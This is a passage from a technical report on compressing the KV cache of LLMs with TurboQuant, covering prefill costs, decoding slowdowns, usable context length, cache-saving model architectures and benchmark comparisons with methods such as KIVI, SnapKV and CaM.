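Compression doesn't reduce the work of prefill, part of which grows in proportion to the prompt. Each token needs about two operations per weight, so a full window of 131,072 tokens takes Llama-3.1-8B about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. The attention part grows with the square of the length, because every token has to look at all the tokens before it:

attention operations = 4 × 4,096 × 32 × L² / 2

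Here L is the prompt length, 32 is the number of layers, and 4,096 is the combined length of a layer's 32 query vectors. The 4 counts one multiplication and one addition for the score, and the same for the value. The division by 2 accounts for each token attending only to itself and earlier tokens. A full context window takes 4.5 × 10¹⁵ of these operations, twice as many as the weights require. The two counts are equal at about 61,000 tokens.

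An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Real software is slower. In the load test by Kübler and colleagues, prompts of about 20,000 tokens should have taken 0.43 seconds at peak speed, and the median wait was 0.76, so the chip ran at a little over half its peak. The last column assumes the same efficiency:

| Prompt length | Share of work in attention | Time at peak speed | Estimated wait |
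|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 12% | 0.15 s | 0.3 s |
| 32,768 | 35% | 0.8 s | 1.4 s |
| 131,072 | 68% | 6.7 s | 12 s |
| 1,048,576 | 94% | 5 min | 9 min |

The last row describes a model of the same shape with a longer context window. Its prompt is eight times as long as the prompt in the row above, and the wait is about 46 times as long.

TurboQuant adds a little to these times because the software must compress keys and values as it stores them. On an A100, Agrawal and Mayer measured waits 10 to 14 percent longer for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of more than 8,000 tokens from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts.

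The cards that gain the most context from compression tend to have much less computing power than an H100. On the RTX 5090, Prateek timed complete queries to Gemma-4-31B, including the model's reasoning before it answered. A query took 17 seconds at 32,000 tokens, 39 seconds at 65,000, over two minutes at 131,000 and five and a half minutes at 250,000. Prateek concluded that users would lose patience before the card ran out of memory. That is about right for back-and-forth work, but a single pass over a large document may be worth a five-minute wait. Prefix caching shortens the wait for follow-up questions.

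### Each new token still reads the whole cache

An operator who uses the saved space for a longer text fills the memory again. The chip then reads as many bytes as before to generate each new token, but it has to decode several times as many numbers from them.

In Prateek's measurements, the slowdown from turbo3 at long contexts depended on the model. On Qwen3.5-27B, turbo3 was 3 percent slower than the 8-bit cache when the context was empty, 28 percent slower at 131,000 tokens and 34 percent slower at 250,000, where it produced 16.3 tokens per second compared with 24.6 for the 8-bit cache. On Gemma-4-31B, running on the same card, it was 7 to 9 percent slower at every length up to 131,000 tokens.

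### How much of the window a model can use

A model may be unable to use a long text even if the text fits in memory and the wait is acceptable. When Kurtić and colleagues filled Llama-3.3-70B's stated window of 128K tokens, with an uncompressed cache, the model scored below 10 percent on the MRCR retrieval test. Four H100s can hold about 450,000 tokens of this model's cache in BF16, so memory wasn't the limit and compressing the cache wouldn't have helped.

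Newer models do better. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens, with tasks such as retrieval, reasoning, question answering and code. They calculated one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 and another for lengths up to a million:

| Model | Score up to 128K | Score up to 1M | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
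| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 33.4 | 24.5 | 27% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The average fall was 24.3 percent. Performance at a million tokens is probably worse than the second column suggests, since the score also averages in all the shorter lengths, and one of its three components is the same in both columns. But the researchers cut the middle out of any text too long for a model's window, so some of the steepest falls may reflect a short window rather than poor use of a long one.

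How much scores fell depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47 when the range was extended to a million tokens, but the model still scored 98 at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt. Code scores fell less than retrieval scores for many models.

Kübler and colleagues got the best result for a model that fits on a single card. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on MRCR with up to a million tokens and describe its accuracy as very competitive at every length. An FP8 cache matched the uncompressed one on the overall score.

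They also found a case where the software, not the model, limited how much of the context window was usable. On H100s, FP8 attention scored 13 percent on a needle-in-a-haystack test at 128,000 tokens, against 91 percent for BF16. The chip was adding up one product per token with too little precision, and at that length the errors became severe. A fix raised the score to 89 percent. With TurboQuant, vLLM computes attention in BF16, which should avoid this fault.

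### Why some long texts are harder than others

Length is only part of what makes long texts difficult for models. Qin and colleagues tested four models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Within each task, they compared texts at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. The longer texts lowered the score by 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and by 2.0 points when it was widely scattered. Two points is a modest loss for models of this kind, though Qin and colleagues call it sharp.

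*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found a much starker contrast, though in far smaller models. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked for the code. A model with 1.5 billion weights answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time when the statement was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu replaced the filler with similar statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 tokens or more.

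Nearly all the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code. This happens because, in the softmax, a key that matches the query almost as well as the right one takes weight from it, while thousands of irrelevant keys take very little. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, answers stayed accurate until the weight on the right statement fell to about 0.35, then got worse quickly.

Du and colleagues argued in 2025 that length alone lowers accuracy, because accuracy fell even when they hid the extra tokens from the model's attention. Liu repeated the procedure at 32,000 tokens and found that hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower accuracy at all. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap in the positions, which doesn't occur in training, and Liu thinks this gap causes the drop. Liu's result answers Du's argument only for simple retrieval. On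 a test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same small model's score from 59 to 36 percent.

People often want long contexts for texts that contain many near-copies, such as a codebase with several versions of a function or a chat history in which the user keeps changing the plan. *AnchorKV*'s retrieval tests showed that rounding errors do the most harm on such texts.

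## How much is left to save on newer models and against other methods?

TurboQuant saves much less memory on many newer models because their designers have already shrunk the cache. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the 4-bit version in vLLM saves about 28 GiB on Llama-3.3-70B but less than 2 GiB on Qwen3.5-35B. The standard versions don't work with latent attention, which several DeepSeek and Kimi models use. Where TurboQuant does work, competing methods are often faster.

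### Designs that shrink the cache

Both Llama models already shrink the cache through grouped-query attention. Newer models go further in three main ways.

Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens, so their cache stops growing once the window is full. In GPT-OSS, half the layers have a window of 128 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, a full-attention layer stores 1,024 times as many tokens as a sliding-window layer, so the design roughly halves the cache. Compressing the small windows isn't worthwhile. When Kübler and colleagues served the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS with an FP8 cache, it ran faster if they left the sliding-window layers in BF16.

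A linear-attention layer updates a fixed-size table of numbers with each token instead of storing a list of past keys and values, so a long text takes no more memory than a short one. The table can't hold every detail of a long text, so designers mix in some full-attention layers. Alibaba's largest open model has 69 linear layers and 23 with full attention, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026), by the developers of the serving program SGLang.

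The third design, multi-head latent attention, stores one short vector, called a latent, per token in each layer. Each head computes its own keys and values from the latent, using matrices learned in training. Red Hat reports that when vLLM added support for this design, together with faster FP8 code, the number of tokens a server could hold for a DeepSeek model rose from 54,560 to 512,000.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines latent and linear attention. It has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as Llama-3.3-70B, but LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) puts its cache at about 27 KB per token, a twelfth of the Llama model's. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 attention layers have a cache that grows with context length, and each of those stores about 1.1 KB per token, compared with 4 KB for a Llama layer.

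DeepSeek-V4.1 leaves even less to compress. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), each layer keeps the last 128 positions in FP8. For the rest of the text, four layers produce a compressed cache in a 4-bit format, and the other layers read from those four. Many layers also merge each pair of tokens into one entry. A query attends to at most 512 of these compressed entries, so even a very long text adds little to what attention reads. TurboQuant usually compresses to 4 bits, so it would save nothing on the part of the cache already stored in that size.

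Some new designs still have large caches. Looped models run the same layers several times per token to get more out of few weights, and some store separate keys and values for each pass. *LoopKV* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ouro-1.4B, which makes four passes and has no grouped-query attention. Its cache takes 768 KiB per token, more than twice as much as Llama-3.3-70B's, although it has a fiftieth of the weights. The paper's compression method, which mixes 4-bit and 2-bit storage and lets some passes share a cache, served eight times as many requests per second as BF16 within the same time limits. But compression errors build up from pass to pass, so results from ordinary models may not carry over to looped ones.

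### What TurboQuant saves on Qwen3.5-35B

With a growing cache in only 10 of Qwen3.5-35B's 40 attention layers, and assuming two KV heads per layer with 256 numbers each, the size formula gives

2 × 10 layers × 2 KV heads × 256 × 2 bytes = 20,480 bytes, or 20 KiB per token

If all 40 layers used full attention, it would be 80 KiB.

vLLM's 4-bit format stores a key of 256 numbers in 130 bytes and a value in 132. That makes 262 bytes instead of 1,024, a ratio of 3.9. Unlike in the Llama models, vLLM exempts no layers here, so the ratio applies to the whole growing cache.

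| Model | Layers with a growing cache | BF16 cache at 131,072 tokens | With 4-bit TurboQuant | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 of 80 | 40 GiB | 11.9 GiB | 28.1 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 16 GiB | 5.7 GiB | 10.3 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-35B, if all layers used full attention | 40 of 40 | 10 GiB | 2.6 GiB | 7.4 GiB |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 10 of 40 | 2.5 GiB | 0.6 GiB | 1.9 GiB |

The Qwen model has the best compression ratio in the table but the smallest saving. Its weights take about 65 GiB in BF16, so for a single user TurboQuant reduces total memory by less than 3 percent. An operator who already uses FP8 would save only another 0.6 GiB.

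The saving still adds up with many users. If 32 people each submit a text of this length, the BF16 caches take up 80 GiB in total, and TurboQuant saves about 60 GiB of that. But Qwen's cache has to hold 16 times as many tokens to take up as much memory as Llama-3.3-70B's, which means far fewer operators will run out of space.

Linear-attention layers also use memory that TurboQuant can't reduce. On Kimi K3, their tables take about 54 MB per request on each of eight GPUs, which is as much as the cache for 2,000 tokens and more than the cache for any shorter request.

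### Which models can use it

TurboQuant in vLLM originally failed to start on models with linear-attention layers. JartX (2026), in *[Feature] TurboQuant*, contributed a fix that vLLM adopted on 5 May. It compresses every full-attention layer and no others. One tester explained that exempting four full-attention layers would forfeit half the saving on a Nemotron model from Nvidia, which has only 8 of them among its 88 layers.

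Another tester in the same discussion, jhsmith409, ran Qwen3.6-35B, which also has 10 full-attention layers out of 40, on an RTX 5090 with 32 GB. Compared with FP8, 4-bit TurboQuant raised the number of tokens the card could hold for one request from about 251,000 to 540,000, while answers came 4 to 5 percent more slowly at every batch size from 1 to 16. That is a good trade on a small card, but the tester couldn't use the extra room because prompts of 119,000 tokens or more crashed the server. vLLM had given the cache so much memory that a linear-attention step couldn't get the 256 MiB it needed. The crash was due to vLLM's estimate of its own memory needs, not the compression.

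Latent attention is a bigger gap. In June 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues listed it as unsupported and named Kimi K2.5 as a poor fit. In late November, vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* still listed TurboQuant only for standard attention. For latent attention, it listed FP8 and, with some kernels, 4-bit hardware formats. On Apple computers, vLLM stops with an error if a user combines TurboQuant with latent attention. An unofficial add-on, PyPI's *turboquant plus vllm*, offers compression for latent-attention models such as DeepSeek-V3 by patching vLLM's code.

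The list also shows no TurboQuant support for attention sinks, an extra softmax term that GPT-OSS uses, so the standard version of vLLM probably can't run GPT-OSS with TurboQuant. AMD's engineers tested GPT-OSS with their own build.

One obstacle to compressing the cache in models with latent attention is that keys and values come from the same stored vector, called the latent. *RoLaQ* (2026) explains that each head multiplies the latent by one matrix to get keys and by another to get values, so a rounding error affects both the attention scores and the content. vLLM's and AMD's versions of TurboQuant give keys more bits or a better codebook than values, which isn't possible when both come from one vector. *RoLaQ* fits the rotation and the rounding range to sample data for both uses at once, and stores the latent at 2-bit precision.

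*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) uses Nvidia's 4-bit format both to store the latent and to calculate with it. It matched BF16's average accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, and its attention kernel ran up to 2.8 times as fast as an FP8 one. Serving throughput for DeepSeek-R1 rose by an average of 27 percent on one workload and 40 percent on another. Memory use on these models can therefore still be reduced somewhat, but other methods are ahead of TurboQuant in doing so.

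Operators of Kimi K3 can also gain capacity without rounding the cached values. When eight GPUs share the work in the usual way, each one holds a full copy of the latent cache. LMSYS reports that dividing the tokens among the GPUs raised capacity from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens, a larger gain than Google claims for TurboQuant.

### How the other methods work

FP8 and the 4-bit hardware formats round to values that the chip can multiply directly, but the 4-bit values fit the data less closely than TurboQuant's codebook does.

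KIVI also rounds, but it adapts to the data. For each group of numbers it stores the minimum and a step size:

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1), code = round((x − min) / step)

KIVI groups keys by channel and values by token. This solves the same problem as TurboQuant's rotation, because a key channel with unusually large numbers gets its own quantization step and doesn't reduce the precision of the other channels. Each key group spans a block of tokens, so KIVI keeps the newest keys in full precision until they fill a block.

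Su and colleagues identified a weakness in grouping across tokens. A few tokens, often at the very start of a text, have much shorter keys than the rest. They widen the range of every group they belong to, which makes the rounding steps coarser for the other tokens in the group. TurboQuant avoids this by storing each vector's length separately. Their method, OScaR, combines the two approaches by rotating the keys, scaling them to the same length, and then rounding by channel as KIVI does. At 2 bits, OScaR used 5.3 times less memory than BF16 and raised throughput by up to 4.1 times.

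Nvidia's KVTC compresses the cache using methods similar to those used for photographs. It transforms the cache with a matrix fitted to sample data, uses more bits for the components that vary most, and compresses the result losslessly. The server has to decompress a cache before the model can use it, so KVTC suits stored conversations better than active ones.

SnapKV deletes tokens. At the end of a prompt, it measures how much attention each earlier token gets from the last few and smooths these scores over neighbouring positions. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens plus the most recent ones. The chip has fewer keys to read and nothing to decode, so answers can come faster.

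Cache Merging, or CaM, also removes tokens but tries to preserve what they contributed. If a query gives weight αₖ to a token that is about to go and αⱼ to one that stays, the layer's output doesn't change if the remaining value becomes

vⱼ + (αₖ / αⱼ) · vₖ

Future queries will have different, still unknown weights, so CaM makes a rougher correction by spreading the removed value evenly over several nearby tokens.

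### What works together with TurboQuant

TurboQuant can be combined with methods that change how many tokens the cache holds or where it is stored. It works with paging, prefix caching and moving caches to ordinary memory, and it should work with SnapKV. Keeping a quarter of the tokens and storing them in vLLM's 4-bit format would shrink the cache in the compressed layers by a factor of about 15. Dropping tokens and rounding the rest would both introduce errors, so the accuracy of each method alone doesn't show how accurate the pair would be. CaM is a worse match because it keeps changing stored values, which would have to be rounded again after each change.

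FP8, NVFP4 and KIVI are alternatives to TurboQuant, since each number can be stored in only one format. Different parts of the cache can still use different formats, as in vLLM's setting with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values. An operator could also use TurboQuant for active conversations and KVTC for stored ones, but this would round the same numbers twice.

### The Bayreuth benchmark

Agrawal and Mayer, at the University of Bayreuth, compared KIVI, TurboQuant, SnapKV and CaM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, using a single A100 with 40 GB of memory. They ran Omar Hory's open-source version of TurboQuant at two settings. One used 4 bits per number, and the other averaged 3.25, with 4 bits for 32 outlier channels and 3 for the other 96. SnapKV deleted three quarters of the tokens. CaM cut the cache to 1,024 tokens after every 32 tokens of the answer.

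The quality scores come from six LongBench datasets. In the table, "questions" is the average of four question-answering sets, and the other columns are one set each:

| Method | Llama: questions | Llama: trivia | Llama: news summaries | Mistral: questions | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 49.9 | 91.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 88.6 | 26.4 |
| KIVI, 2 bits | 49.1 | 92.6 | 27.0 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 27.0 |
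| KIVI, 4 bits | 50.7 | 91.7 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 88.5 | 27.7 |
| TurboQuant, 3.25 bits | 48.2 | 84.8 | 16.4 | 42.8 | 88.1 | 15.9 |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 50.1 | 90.1 | 16.2 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 16.0 |
| SnapKV | 52.8 | 92.0 | 23.0 | 43.6 | 86.3 | 24.3 |
| CaM | 53.7 | 91.7 | 17.6 | 44.8 | 85.4 | 16.7 |

At 4 bits, TurboQuant scored within half a point of the uncompressed model on questions but about 40 percent lower on summaries. A fault in the code or the settings seems more likely to have caused the drop than Agrawal and Mayer's explanation, that small errors accumulate over the whole text. If they were right, the version with more bits should have done better, but the two scored almost the same, and Google's test found no such drop. Agrawal and Mayer ran the summaries only once because each run took three to four days.

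With both models, KIVI at 2 bits answered questions better than TurboQuant at 3.25 bits, the reverse of Google's result. KIVI was also the most consistent method across tasks, and Agrawal and Mayer recommend it when an operator doesn't know what users will ask.

They also conclude that compression can improve accuracy, since SnapKV and CaM beat the uncompressed Llama model at answering questions, but a difference in software probably explains the gain. The uncompressed model ran in KIVI's code, while SnapKV and CaM ran in a different program. CaM also barely compressed the cache on this kind of task, too little to explain a gain of almost 4 points. It shrank the cache by a factor of 1.07 to 1.26 on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, and not at all on NarrativeQA, probably because most answers ended before the first round of merging.

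The second table gives the efficiency results for Qasper prompts of more than 8,000 tokens. Agrawal and Mayer show throughput only in a chart, so that column is in words and covers all the datasets they timed:

| Method | Compression ratio | Wait for first token, Llama | Wait for first token, Mistral | Throughput against uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIVI, 2 bits | 5.28 | +6% | +3% | somewhat lower |
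| KIVI, 4 bits | 3.18 | +6% | +4% | somewhat lower |
| TurboQuant, 3.25 bits | 4.27 | +20% | +33% | much lower |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 3.76 | +12% | +10% | much lower |
| SnapKV | 4.00 | +3% | +0.5% | equal on Llama, higher on Mistral |
| CaM | 1.13 to 1.22 | +2% | −0.4% | somewhat lower |

The compression ratios include overheads, so 4-bit KIVI reaches 3.2 instead of 4 because its minimum and step size add one bit per number. CaM's ratio depended on the task and reached 14.2 when the model had to summarise long government reports.

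TurboQuant's ratios need some caution because Hory's implementation stored the codes unpacked. If each code took up a whole byte, the real saving would be less than twofold, and the ratios of 3.76 and 4.27 would apply only to packed codes. The ratios were also 18 percent higher for Mistral on NarrativeQA than anywhere else, and in that test the 4-bit version produced its first token 15 percent sooner than the uncompressed model. TurboQuant uses the same number of bits for every vector, whatever the text, which doesn't fit Agrawal and Mayer's suggestion that longer and more varied texts compress better. The TurboQuant runs may have cut some prompts short, since the longest had 81,496 tokens and Mistral's window is 32,000.

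The compression ratio alone is a poor guide to performance. SnapKV and 4-bit TurboQuant shrank the cache by almost the same factor, but SnapKV had the highest throughput and TurboQuant was among the slowest. Hory's code probably accounts for part of that gap, but AMD's kernel work showed that throughput can vary a lot at the same compression ratio.
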